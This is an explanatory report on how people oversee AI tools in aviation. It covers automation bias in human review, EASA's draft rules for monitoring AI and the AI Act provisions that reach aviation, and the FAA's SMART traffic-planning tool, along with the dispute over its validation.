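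Automated advice can also anchor a person's judgement, so that they interpret the evidence in light of it. If software draws a box around a mark on an engine blade, a technician may look first for signs of a crack and think less about whether the mark is dirt. If the software draws no box, the same technician may take a faint crack for a scratch. These effects add to other difficulties, such as the tendency of baggage screeners to overlook rare targets.

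### What two imperfect checks achieve together

Suppose an AI misses 10% of true cases and a person working alone misses 20%. If their errors were independent, the share that passed both would be:

0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02, or 2%

Out of 1,000 true cases, the AI would flag 900. The person would find 80 of the other 100, leaving 20 undetected. But the 20% figure describes a person working without the AI. The calculation needs the share that the person misses among cases on which the AI is silent. If that share is 60%, the result is:

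0.10 × 0.60 = 0.06, or 6%

Now 60 cases go undetected, three times as many as first calculated. The review is still useful because it finds 40 cases that the AI missed.

A reviewer who misses 20% of defects when working alone might miss 60% of those the AI also missed, for two reasons. Some defects are hard for both the AI and the person to detect, such as a crack in a badly lit image. The reviewer may also search less carefully because the AI flagged nothing. To separate the two effects, auditors can mix the cases the AI missed with ordinary ones and give them to reviewers who have not seen its output. If those reviewers miss 45% of the defects the AI missed, difficulty accounts for the rise from 20% to 45%, and reliance on the AI accounts for the rest. A different review procedure might reduce the reliance, but the hard cases may need a better camera or another inspection method.

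The calculation also assumes that the person accepts all 900 correct flags. If they wrongly dismiss 5% of them, they miss another 45 cases. That brings the total missed to 105, slightly more than the 100 that the AI would have missed alone. This is a realistic risk, since McCarley notes in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* that people tend to disregard imperfect aids even when the aids' advice would help.

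### Which remedies work

One remedy is to have people make their own judgement before they see the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI systems that audit software, summarises earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance. Judging first addresses anchoring and makes people search cases that the AI would have passed, but it loses most of the time the AI saves. A controller with seconds to respond to an alert could not do it, but a maintenance organisation could do it for every critical part, or for a random share of routine ones.

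Showing the AI's confidence requires fewer resources. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), displaying confidence levels helped people rely on the AI more when it was right and less when it was wrong, though users still tended to follow wrong advice. A confidence display works only if the scores are accurate, since a wrong answer with 99% confidence may be more persuasive than one with no score. It also does little to help people catch omissions unless the system shows confidence scores for cases it did not flag.

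The research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* suggests that explanations can increase over-reliance on automated advice, but reduce it when they make checking the answer easier than doing the task alone. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) notes that earlier studies linked stronger over-reliance to more elaborate explanations and harder tasks. A paragraph explaining why a route is safe gives a controller more to read and perhaps more reason to agree, whereas a display of two aircraft's projected paths and their closest distance can be checked against the radar.

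In *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2026) tested a visual explanation with 11 experts, mostly controller instructors, and 10 student controllers. An algorithm proposed ways to resolve conflicts between aircraft. One display showed only the proposed solution, and another added a heatmap of the good and bad trajectories the algorithm had explored. The heatmap reduced mental workload, as measured from brain activity, and made participants more willing to use the system. That willingness is a benefit only if controllers can still recognise the system's mistakes. The research questions concerned workload and acceptance, so the results do not establish whether controllers would catch more bad advice with the heatmap.

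Training about the problem has a modest effect. In a second experiment, Skitka tested 144 students, some alone and some in two-person crews. One group learned that they could check the aid's instructions, a second that they must check them, and a third learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Out of six wrong instructions, the first group followed an average of 3.84, the second 3.31, and the third 2.59, about a third fewer than the first. The training did not reduce omissions.

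Two simpler measures, showing half the students the word "Verify" beside every instruction and adding a second crew member, had no significant effect on either kind of error. However, the co-pilots also had arithmetic problems to solve, and real crews have more training and clearer roles. An airline should not assume that requiring two signatures will halve the number of errors.

Telling people they are accountable does not necessarily make them feel accountable. Mosier and colleagues tried to manipulate pilots' accountability, but this did not significantly affect their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors. However, the researchers made this comparison after the experiment, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

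Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency appears when tasks compete for attention, which is a reason to limit reviewers' workload. The reason to rotate reviewers is that people find it hard to stay alert during long periods of passive monitoring. Neither reason establishes how many alerts an hour one person can review or how often reviewers should rotate. An airline would have to find those limits by measuring how often reviewers miss errors at different workloads and times in a shift.

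Fatigue research has a similar gap. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* studied military operators who used an automatic aid to look for undersea threats. The operators worked without the aid only when rested, so the experiment could not directly measure how much the aid helped or harmed them when tired.

Alternating between assisted and manual work may also preserve the skill reviewers need. In simulated air traffic control, people who are better at detecting conflicts manually are faster and more accurate when automation fails, although skill explains only part of the difference. According to *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, FAA guidance already recommends that pilots maintain their manual flying skills and continually check whether automated outputs are reasonable. Dispatchers could plan some routes without the tool,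 and supervisors could compare the results.

### Overseeing single decisions and the whole system

Individual reviewers will miss some errors, so other people need to look for patterns across many decisions. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) propose a framework that combines both kinds of oversight. They define human oversight as people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce its risks, and consider it effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. An organisation must therefore assign and train its overseers, and can't count someone who merely happens to see the output.

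The framework has three layers. In real-time oversight, people can correct or stop individual outputs before they cause harm. In systemic oversight, developers and other specialists examine performance over time and can change the model, the task or how people use it. Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts.

Gaube and colleagues apply the framework to air traffic control. In their example, AI forecasts traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead, predicts aircraft trajectories and conflicts, and recommends ways to resolve them. A controller can accept, modify or override a recommendation, check it with a pilot or supervisor, or temporarily disable the function. The failures they list include a recommendation that resolves one conflict but creates another.

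A controller who spots and overrides a bad recommendation protects the aircraft involved, but the same fault could recur in another sector an hour later. If the system logs its intermediate steps, including the wind estimates it used, engineers can compare this override with others in a weekly or monthly review. They might find that most of the bad recommendations occurred in strong crosswinds, and then correct the model or restrict its use in those conditions. Compliance staff could demand evidence that the correction worked, or suspend the system.

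To monitor successfully, overseers must have the necessary information and be able to notice and interpret it. Intervention requires people with the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an action that is feasible in the situation. Identifying which of these conditions is missing helps to diagnose a weak review process. Skitka's students had accurate gauges in front of them, but many did not use them. A dispatcher whose only weather data comes from the tool lacks the information needed to check it.

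The framework has not been tested as a way to reduce errors. Its developers filled in the templates themselves, for air traffic control and three other uses, and did not compare control rooms that used the framework with ones that didn't. They say oversight is almost always feasible in air traffic control, but feasible oversight can still be ineffective. Metzger and Parasuraman's controllers had every opportunity to find the conflict and still did worse with an imperfect aid.

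Gaube and colleagues warn more generally that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, and that organisations may blame the overseer for failures that the designers or managers caused. In their air traffic example, they identify two risks, heavy workload and unclear responsibility between controllers and supervisors.

### When human review adds safety

Human review can still help despite these weaknesses. Skitka's students caught nearly half of the aid's errors, even though they had little training and several tasks to do at once. Controllers also have information that an AI may lack, such as a pilot's explanation over the radio. Review may be worth the cost even if it stops only a minority of dangerous errors, as long as reviewers don't introduce too many new ones by rejecting good advice.

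The reviewer needs information that does not depend on the AI. In Bowden and colleagues' experiment, highlights that worked helped people notice that the resolving tool had failed, but highlights that failed at the same time as the tool made detection worse. The reviewer also needs enough time to use this independent information, and must be able to reject the advice without being penalized for the delay. Where seconds matter, an automatic limit on what the AI can do may be more reliable than a person's approval.

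An organisation should also measure whether its reviewers are catching errors. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* describes reliance as excessive if people accept a system's suggestions more often than the system is right, or accept wrong suggestions more often than correct ones. For example, if a tool is right on 90 of 100 suggestions and dispatchers accept 95, they have accepted at least five wrong ones.

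To measure how well dispatchers catch wrong suggestions, auditors need to know which suggestions were correct and calculate separate acceptance rates for correct and wrong ones. An overall acceptance rate of 90% doesn't show whether dispatchers rejected the wrong suggestions or the correct ones. If they accept 92% of correct suggestions and 88% of wrong ones, their review barely separates the two. If they accepted only 30% of the wrong ones, it would be stopping most of the bad advice.

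## Europe's draft rules on monitoring AI in service

In November 2025, EASA published its first draft rules for AI in aviation. They would require organisations to keep checking an AI system's performance for as long as they use it. EASA released the draft for public comment as Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07.

The draft sets general requirements for trustworthy AI in every branch of aviation. EASA told Halldale, for the trade article *Navigating the Runway*, that a second proposal will link these requirements to existing aviation regulations. Until then, airlines don't have to comply with the draft. EASA plans to amend the rules on pilot and controller licensing, air traffic services, aerodromes, drone traffic and ground handling, among others. The ground handling rules could then cover AI-guided baggage tugs, which ICAO's safety management standard may leave out.

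The comment period closed in March 2026. As of 10 September, EASA had not yet responded to the comments or issued the second proposal it had planned for 2026, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

The rulemaking builds on Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper on AI, from March 2024. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 for comment until 12 August. It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), symbolic AI (reasoning from explicit rules) and systems that run with little or no human involvement. Because the concept paper is guidance, Issue 03 does not yet bind operators.

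### The AI levels

EASA sorts AI systems into levels by how they share work with people. The levels below combine EASA's descriptions with sublevels from Halldale and from 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a drone-regulation blog's summary of the draft. Some of the examples are hypothetical.

| Level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers or analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | Sorting archived sensor data |
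| 1A | Adds to the information a person uses | An enhanced weather radar picture |
| 1B | Supports a person's decision | Suggesting reroutes to a dispatcher |
| 2A | Acts automatically under a person's direction | Adjusting the autopilot while a pilot supervises |
| 2B | Shares tasks with a person who supervises it | Handling several air traffic tasks alongside a controller |
| 3A | Decides and acts, but a person can override it | A drone flight with a remote supervisor |
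| 3B | Decides and acts, and nobody can override it | A drone flight with no supervisor |

The draft rules cover Levels 1 and 2, and Issue 03 explores Level 3. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035, and none at 3B until about 2050. So for the next few years, most monitoring will cover tools that advise people.

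EASA uses safety impact as a second criterion because a system at a low level can still pose a high risk. A Level 1 tool that fails to warn a controller of a conflict could contribute to a collision, while a Level 2 system that schedules baggage carts might only cause delays. According to 120magl, organisations would grade each hazard from H1 (deaths) to H5 (no effect), estimate its likelihood per hour of operation, and derive an assurance level from AL2 to AL6. They would have to produce more evidence for higher risks.

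According to 120magl, the draft excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic, systems that learn during operation, and hybrid AI (which mixes machine learning with explicit reasoning) where the safety impact is high. The first exclusion makes sense because testing cannot show that catastrophic failures are rare enough.

### What organisations would have to monitor

EASA told Halldale that the draft would require organisations to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations from them, and keep traceable records for oversight and investigations. For the hypothetical maintenance tool that flags safety-relevant log entries, the indicator might be sensitivity, with a minimum of 85%. A deviation would be an audit estimate below 85% or an alarm on the weekly chart.

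The organisation chooses the indicator, and a poor choice can hide a decline in the tool's performance. If the maintenance organisation had chosen precision, its indicator would have improved when the supplier raised the cut-off, even though the tool then missed far more hazards. A regulator who checks only that indicators exist would not notice this problem, so inspectors need to ask which kind of error each one measures.

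Records also have to contain enough to reconstruct a decision. For the maintenance tool, that means the original entry, the model version, the cut-off, the tool's answer and what the engineer did about it. Auditors need the version to tell whether an update caused a run of errors, and the engineer's action to tell whether human review stopped any of them. The organisation also has to keep the unflagged entries, or it can't look for misses later.

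Risk assessment starts before approval and continues in service. The regulatory affairs team at CAE, which trains pilots and builds simulators, told Halldale that an organisation must consider both ordinary system failures and hazards specific to AI. When the organisation identifies a new hazard, it must assess the hazard, reduce the risk, and monitor whether the measure works. This continuing assessment could catch changes that drift monitors miss, such as the battery fault that became relevant to safety after an accident elsewhere, but only if the people who read accident reports also know what the tool was trained to flag.

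EASA advises national authorities to ask applicants how they will detect and manage falling performance, data drift, cyber threats, misuse, incidents and unexpected behaviour. It also suggests asking for the monitoring plan before any detailed discussion of how to approve the system. Asking early is sensible, because an organisation that leaves monitoring until after approval may find that its supplier's software doesn't log the data required for an audit.

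EASA expects people who oversee AI to have a realistic role, training, clear responsibility, alerts, and a way to override the system and recover from its errors. According to 120magl's summary, the draft's article on human-centred design adds explanations that users can apply during operations, a shared picture of the situation, and ways to manage errors. 120magl's example from air traffic control is an assistant that explains its proposed solution to a conflict and lets the controller override it at once.

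EASA has also reclassified over-reliance. Issue 02 of the concept paper listed it under the ethics objectives, beside emotional attachment to an AI system. Waller's November 2025 slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, show it moving to human factors, the study of how people perform with equipment. The move matters for monitoring because human-factors specialists routinely measure behaviour. They can count how many wrong suggestions a dispatcher accepts, whereas an ethics assessment might record only that the risk exists.

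### Why every update becomes a controlled change

EASA would not allow a certified system to learn while it operates. Developers would have to train it offline and introduce each new version through a documented change process. Monitoring in service can reveal that the model has become less accurate, but the model can't correct itself.

The ban gives audits a stable model to measure. If a model adjusted itself after every flight, a sample from March would come from a different version than the one in use in April, and investigators might be unable to reproduce the answer a pilot saw. With a fixed version, 600 checks spread over a month all test the same model, although its accuracy may still change as conditions do.

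In a controlled update to the maintenance tool, engineers might collect recent entries with confirmed answers, including the misses that auditors found, then retrain the model and test it on entries not used to train either version. They would compare the two versions by type of entry, since a model that improves on battery faults may get worse on hydraulic leaks. They would then update the risk assessment, record the change, release the new version under its own number, and draw a fresh audit sample.

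All this takes time, during which the old model keeps making errors. If the maintenance tool's error rate rose from 2% to 4%, a three-month update would add 1,200 errors to those that built up before anyone noticed the problem. Returning to an earlier version would not help, because it was not trained on the new kind of entry either. The organisation needs a temporary measure that works without retraining, such as having engineers read all entries of the affected type.

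A new cut-off, a different weather feed or a revised list of aircraft types can shift a system's error rates as much as retraining. An organisation that applied its change process only to retrained models would not examine these changes.

### When a tool can escape qualification

Many AI tools are not installed on aircraft. Engineers may use them to write test cases, search maintenance records or draft safety analyses. In aviation, qualifying a tool means producing evidence that it is reliable enough for a particular use. EASA proposes that a tool may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its outputs. If an organisation relies on unverified outputs in safety-related work, the tool needs qualification to a level that matches the risk.

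The principle predates AI. Under DO-178C, the main international standard for aircraft software, developers must qualify a tool if it replaces or reduces a required step and nobody verifies its output. The standard counts software verification as independent when someone other than the software's developer does it, but doesn't specify what that person may see beforehand. EASA's paper doesn't define "fully" or "independently".

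If "fully" means every output, it includes the entries the tool doesn't flag. In the maintenance example, engineers would have to read all 20,000 entries. At two minutes each, that would take about 670 hours a month, or the work of roughly four people, and the tool would save no reading time. It could still be useful for putting urgent entries first. If it missed one, engineers would still read it, but later.

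Independence is harder to establish. Even an engineer who did not develop the AI may defer to its answer after seeing it, a tendency known as automation bias. An organisation that based its case for an exemption on how well its reviewers perform without seeing the AI's answers would overstate its protection.

To be usefully independent, the verifier would have to work from the original evidence and reach a judgement before seeing the tool's. If that is too slow, the organisation could at least plant known errors in the tool's output and count how many the verifier accepts. If the verifier accepted many of them, the tool would need qualification regardless of the written procedure.

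Some outputs are much easier to check than to produce. Ordinary software can test an AI-planned route against closed airspace, terrain and fuel reserves, using data that the AI did not supply. This avoids the fatigue and deference to the AI that can affect human reviewers. The software can show that a route is acceptable but not that it is the best one available, so the exemption would fit a tool for which the only safety-related claim is that its routes are legal and flyable.

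According to 120magl, the draft excludes AI verification tools that lack independent human checks. This closes an obvious loophole, since a second AI is a weaker verifier than a person if both models were trained on similar data and could share the same blind spots. But the rule still relies on people, whose checks the first AI's answer may already have influenced.

### How the EU AI Act reaches aviation

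The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, entered into force in August 2024. Its heaviest obligations concern high-risk systems, which include safety components of many regulated products. Most of the Act does not apply directly to products covered by aviation safety law. Instead, Article 108 amends Regulation 2018/1139, the basic law of European aviation safety. The amendment requires the European Commission to take account of the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act when it writes certain aviation rules about AI safety components. EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 in response to that section.

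The section covers how developers must design and document a system. Several duties that matter for monitoring are elsewhere in the Act, so Article 108 does not extend them to aviation.

| Duty | Where the AI Act puts it | Carried into aviation by Article 108? |
|---|---|---|
| Manage risks throughout the system's life | Article 9, Section 2 | Yes |
| Build the system to log events automatically | Article 12, Section 2 | Yes |
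| Design the system so that people can oversee it | Article 14, Section 2 | Yes |
| Keep the logs, normally for at least six months | Articles 19 and 26, Section 3 | No |
| Assign competent people to oversee the system | Article 26, Section 3 | No |
| Run a post-market monitoring system | Article 72, Chapter IX | No |

Article 108 of the EU AI Act leads to rules requiring a logging function in cockpit systems, but aviation law has to determine who must keep the logs and for how long. Safety management, occurrence reporting and continuing airworthiness already cover part of what the Act calls post-market monitoring, meaning the supplier's collection and analysis of data from systems in use. EASA's proposed indicators and records would add duties specific to AI. Article 9 also supports monitoring indirectly, since it requires developers to use post-market data when they assess risks.

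Some of an airline's AI systems do fall directly under the Act. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including software that monitors employees or evaluates their performance. If an airline used AI to rate its pilots for promotion, all six duties in the table would apply to the airline or its supplier. An airline could face a firm deadline for keeping the logs of its staff-rating software while the equivalent rule for a conflict-detection aid was still in draft. Monitoring of a dispatch tool would probably depend on safety management rules and EASA's second proposal, because the tool is neither part of an aircraft nor a way of managing staff.

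In July 2026, days before most of the high-risk obligations were due to start, lawmakers delayed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation 2026/1744. The new start dates are 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). These dates won't move if technical standards are late. For aviation safety components, the Commission still has to adopt the aviation rules that would put the requirements into effect. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) notes that the new regulation also amends Regulation 2018/1139.

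A transitional rule could discourage airlines from updating systems that the Act covers directly. A high-risk system already in service on the start date generally stays outside the Act's high-risk obligations unless its design later changes significantly. An airline that installed staff-rating software in November 2027 would therefore have a reason to avoid large changes, even if monitoring showed that the software needed them. How much the rule discourages updates will depend largely on whether retraining on new data counts as a significant design change.

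The Omnibus also relaxed two duties. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that suppliers no longer have to follow a Commission template for their post-market monitoring plans. An aviation supplier could therefore build its plan around its existing safety reports. Organisations that use AI must now take measures to support their staff's knowledge of it, whereas the original Act required them to ensure a sufficient level of knowledge. Those using high-risk systems must still make sure that the people overseeing those systems are competent.

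### Pilots, companies and the regulator

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants people to remain the only decision-makers. It told Halldale that rules should not give AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings. That position conflicts with Level 2, where an AI system may act automatically under supervision. EASA would instead require more assurance as the system's authority and safety impact increase.

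The association also considers "black box" systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or trace how they reach a decision. Applied strictly, this standard would rule out many neural networks, including those that recognise runways in camera images. An accuracy audit can show how often such a network errs without explaining any single answer. That may be enough for an advisory tool whose user has other information, but it is weak evidence that a system is safe when its failures must be too rare to measure. EASA is less strict and asks for as much explanation as the safety and operational context requires.

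The pilots' association and EASA largely agree on monitoring. The association wants AI performance checked continuously within safety management systems, as with other safety-critical equipment. It warns that an AI system outside its operational design domain, the stated conditions in which it is meant to work, may stop answering or produce a false answer without alerting the user.

A harder disagreement may come over data. To judge human oversight, auditors need to know which suggestions a pilot accepted or rejected, but those records could also be used to discipline the pilot or improve a manufacturer's product. The association insists on collective consent, protection from punitive use, and compensation when companies profit from the data. These conditions would make some audits slower to arrange. But pilots who fear punishment may follow a doubtful suggestion just to avoid a recorded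 override, which would make the data unreliable.

Digital Watch's *EU aviation regulator opens debate on AI oversight and safety* reports that firms are assessing whether compliance could slow development or weaken their competitive position. CAE describes the framework more favourably, as a way to ensure that any AI system meets safety expectations by design. Mitchell advises training organisations to start with Level 1 systems and build competence while they wait for rules on the higher levels. EASA argues that low-risk applications can move faster under a graded system, and that some AI brings safety benefits conventional methods could not achieve.

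### The American roadmap and the joint standard

The FAA published its Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance in 2024. Like EASA, the FAA separates models that stay fixed after training from models that keep learning in use, and it favours introducing AI gradually, starting with lower-risk applications. The roadmap is a plan and imposes no monitoring duties, whereas EASA has already drafted specifications. Separate federal rules cover the FAA's own use of AI.

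SAE International, a US-based standards body, and its European counterpart EUROCAE are also writing a common technical standard for AI in aviation, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), the standard was still in development in June 2026, with a target date of December.

Existing software standards fit machine learning poorly. Under DO-178C, engineers trace each requirement through the design to particular lines of code, and back again. A neural network has no line of code for "recognise a runway in fog". Its behaviour comes from training data and millions of numerical weights, so the link between a requirement and the finished system is statistical. Evidence of the system's performance in testing and in service has to make up for some of the missing traceability.

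*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* criticises both ED-324 and NPA 2025-07 for offering no structural test of whether the document that governs an AI system is complete. Without such a test, an operator could submit a monitoring plan with ten well-defined indicators, none of which measures how often the system misses something.

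## The FAA's AI tool for planning air traffic

The FAA both regulates AI and uses it. On 21 September 2026, it launched a planning tool called SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) at the three main airports around Washington, D.C. SMART forecasts where too many flights will need the same airspace or runways at once, and suggests changes to routes and departure times to spread them out. *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA extended SMART on 10 November to all 22 centres that handle flights between airports.

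### What SMART predicts and who reviews it

SMART draws on about 200 data streams. The FAA's fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* lists airline schedules, weather, airport capacity and airspace conditions among the inputs. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* also lists controller staffing. SMART makes forecasts hours, days or weeks ahead and updates them as new data arrive. According to Flying, transportation officials hope to extend the forecasts to six months.

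The Dallas Morning News' *New FAA Artificial-Intelligence Software Is Helping Cut Flight Delays at DFW Airport* describes one suggestion from SMART. A cargo flight from Tampa was due at Dallas/Fort Worth when demand exceeded the airport's capacity. SMART recommended a shorter route to the south, controllers accepted it, and the flight arrived 12 minutes early.

FAA staff review every recommendation the tool makes, and leaders at local air traffic facilities can then accept or decline it, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Rolls Out AI-Enabled Air Traffic Control Tool at DC Airports*. The main users are traffic managers, who plan the flow of flights across the airspace. Airlines see the same forecasts and can change their plans before departure.

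Controllers still separate aircraft themselves, using systems that the FAA keeps apart from SMART. A bad suggestion from SMART is therefore unlikely to cause a collision directly, but it could delay a flight unnecessarily or send extra traffic to controllers who are already busy.

It is less clear who makes the final decision on a suggestion. In a letter of 9 October, published by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026), House Democrats asked whether controllers can override a suggestion after local leaders have accepted it, and how the FAA documents such overrides. Without a record of overrides, auditors could not tell how many reviewers had missed a bad suggestion.

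### What the FAA has published

The FAA's main performance figures for SMART cover reroutes. By mid-November, the tool had helped reroute nearly 180 flights, or fewer than four a day since launch. Each reroute saved an average of more than 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel.

These averages describe only the suggestions that people accepted. The FAA has not published how many suggestions SMART made, how many its staff rejected, or how many accepted reroutes made a flight slower. NASA's report on the Dallas rerouting tool was more informative because it gave the numbers of suggestions, requests and approvals.

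The FAA also hasn't explained how it calculates the savings. Scripps News' *FAA turns to AI to cut delays and shorten flights nationwide* reports an FAA example of a flight from Tampa to Dallas that saved 42 minutes. If this was the same cargo flight, both numbers could be correct, because a flight that arrived 12 minutes early instead of 30 minutes late would have gained 42 minutes. But the 30-minute delay would be a forecast that nobody can check.

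The FAA has published no error rates, validation results or monitoring plan for the tool's forecasts. It planned to evaluate the tool for 90 days, until 20 December, but expanded it nationwide on day 50. At a House hearing on 1 December, FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford said the agency was still validating SMART with airlines. When asked which benchmarks would show that the tool was ready to expand, he named none, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation*.

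Three days after the expansion, a communications failure stopped flights across the country for nearly five hours. *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA ruled out SMART as a cause. Bedford blamed a contractor's technician for forcing through a router change on a faulty fibre line, which flooded a backup line with signals, according to Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026). The outage still complicates the evaluation of SMART, because any overload that it predicted for those hours did not occur once flights were stopped. Auditors should therefore score that day separately.

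### The dispute over testing in service

Bedford argues that the FAA can safely test SMART in everyday use because it is separate from the controllers' systems. He told the hearing that the FAA had assigned a safety officer to the project and had expanded it because airlines and others wanted to try it on more routes. He also described a storm that moved faster than the FAA's weather picture showed, forcing 19 flights bound for Reagan National Airport to divert. He said SMART's weather predictions could have helped planners find routes around it. The FAA could test this claim by running SMART on the data available before the storm and checking whether it would have given planners enough warning.

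Air Space Intelligence, which built SMART, also makes Flyways, the tool Alaska Airlines' dispatchers use. Its chief executive, Phillip Buckendorf, says that SMART doesn't automate air traffic control. In KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?*, he compares it to a chess aid that shows a player several moves ahead. The traffic manager decides whether to follow SMART's advice.

The controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, has supported the general idea more than SMART itself. In April, its president, Nick Daniels, said that controllers had lacked a system for managing the national airspace before the day begins, according to AVweb's *FAA SMART Airspace Tool Could Demo In September*. But WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026) reports that when SMART launched, the union said it had taken no part in the design, testing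 or implementation and could not judge the effect on controllers.

Rep. Don Beyer, a Democrat whose Virginia district includes Reagan National, accused the FAA of using his constituents as "guinea pigs" and called for it to suspend the tool immediately. Graham (2026), in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*, reports that a conversation with Bedford eased some of his worries, but a week later Beyer still co-led the letter asking for a pause. According to FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*, he wants the FAA to show, through controllers' feedback and independently verified testing, that SMART is safe and reliable, and to publish the findings.

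On 13 October, 23 other Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine SMART. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA’s AI-Based Air Traffic Tools* says they want to know whether the FAA has measurable performance standards and a process for continuous monitoring. In a letter of 24 November, lawmakers complained that they had still received no substantive evidence that the FAA had validated the tool before expanding it. They also cited reports that the FAA may have retaliated against employees who raised concerns, according to CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool*. The FAA declined to comment to the press. If the reports are true, the FAA may be discouraging the people best placed to notice bad suggestions.

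Bedford's argument for testing in service is reasonable where collisions are concerned, but it does not show that the forecasts are accurate or that acting on them reduces delays. Beyer's demand for independent testing is also sensible, though any tester will have trouble scoring forecasts that people have already acted on.

### How acting on a forecast hides whether it was right

Suppose SMART predicts that 60 aircraft will enter a sector that can handle 50. Traffic managers reroute 12 of them, 48 arrive, and no overload occurs. The record would also show no overload if the forecast had been a false alarm. Because managers change the outcome by acting on the forecast, the usual method of comparing a prediction with what happened no longer works.

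In a hypothetical example, SMART predicts 100 overloads in a month. Managers act on 80 of the predictions, and none of those overloads occur. They do not act on the other 20, and 12 of those overloads occur.

An auditor who counted all 100 predictions would find 12 overloads, a hit rate of 12%. That figure is likely too low, because managers may have prevented many of the other predicted overloads. Counting only the 20 predictions that managers didn't act on gives 12 out of 20, or 60%, but that isn't the tool's hit rate either.

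The relevant hit rate, called precision, is the share of the 100 predicted overloads that would have occurred if nobody had acted. It depends on what would have happened in the 80 cases where managers intervened.

| Overloads that would have occurred among the 80 | Added to the 12 observed | True hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 12% |
| 40 (50%) | 52 | 52% |
| 48 (60%) | 60 | 60% |
| 72 (90%) | 84 | 84% |
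| All 80 | 92 | 92% |

The 60% figure would be a fair estimate only if the 20 untouched cases resembled the other 80, and they probably don't. Managers are likely to act on the predictions they find most convincing, which would make the true hit rate higher than 60%. But they may also act on doubtful predictions when rerouting is easy, and leave likely overloads alone when there is nowhere else to send the traffic, so the true rate could be lower. Even if managers had chosen the 20 cases at random, sampling error would leave a range of about 36% to 81%.

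SMART's forecasts may affect traffic even when traffic managers don't act on them, because airlines see the forecasts too. An airline might move two flights out of a crowded period before any traffic manager acts. Some of the eight predicted overloads that never appeared could therefore have been correct predictions, with airlines preventing the overloads.

Reroutes can also distort the count of misses. If managers move 12 flights into a neighbouring sector and overload it, the record shows an overload that SMART did not predict. Auditors might count this as a miss, although the reroute caused the overload. They need the original flight plans to distinguish these overloads from real misses.

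Rerouting aircraft does not move a storm, so auditors can still compare SMART's predicted storm position with radar. They can also score the last forecast SMART made after managers changed the routes, because it already accounts for those changes, though a late forecast is easier to get right than one made hours earlier. Neither check shows whether the forecast that prompted the reroutes was right.

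### Four partial solutions

#### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, a system runs on live data but nobody acts on its outputs. The FAA could have run SMART this way at one centre for a summer, stored its predictions without showing them to traffic managers, and compared them with the traffic that followed. The predictions then could not have affected the traffic they predicted.

But managers would still have acted on forecasts from their existing tools. If those tools and SMART both predicted an overload and managers prevented it, SMART's prediction would look like a false alarm. Shadow mode also can't show how managers respond to SMART's advice, or whether they stop noticing problems that SMART fails to predict.

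The FAA has published no results from a shadow trial. It could still test updates in shadow mode, running a new version beside the one in use without acting on its output. But this comparison would sometimes favour the wrong version. If the current version correctly predicts an overload and managers prevent it, a new version that predicted no overload will appear correct.

#### Comparison with unassisted forecasts

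An accurate tool may not be useful if the existing method is just as good. The natural comparison for SMART is the FAA's Traffic Flow Management System. The FAA plans to replace that system over the next five years, according to its *Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS)*.

The cases where the two systems disagree are the most informative. Suppose SMART runs in shadow mode and predicts 30 overloads that the old system does not. Managers see only the old system's forecasts, so they have no forecast-based reason to act in these cases. If 21 of the overloads occur, SMART correctly predicted 21 that the old system missed. The true number of correct predictions could be higher, because managers might have prevented some of the other nine on their own judgement.

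The comparison becomes harder once managers can see SMART's output, because their own forecasts are then no longer unassisted. The old system will also eventually disappear, so an audit would need to save that system's forecasts for as long as it keeps running.

Auditors could instead compare delays at centres with and without SMART, adjusting for weather and traffic. A gradual rollout makes this possible because some centres get the tool later than others. The FAA gave the tool to all 22 centres on day 50, so it had no comparison group for the rest of its evaluation. The 90 days also run from late September to late December, so they cannot show how SMART performs during summer thunderstorms.

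#### Calibration checks

If a forecasting tool gives probabilities, auditors can check its calibration, meaning whether events happen as often as it predicts. If it gives each of 200 possible overloads a 30% chance, about 60 should occur. The FAA has not said whether SMART shows probabilities to its users.

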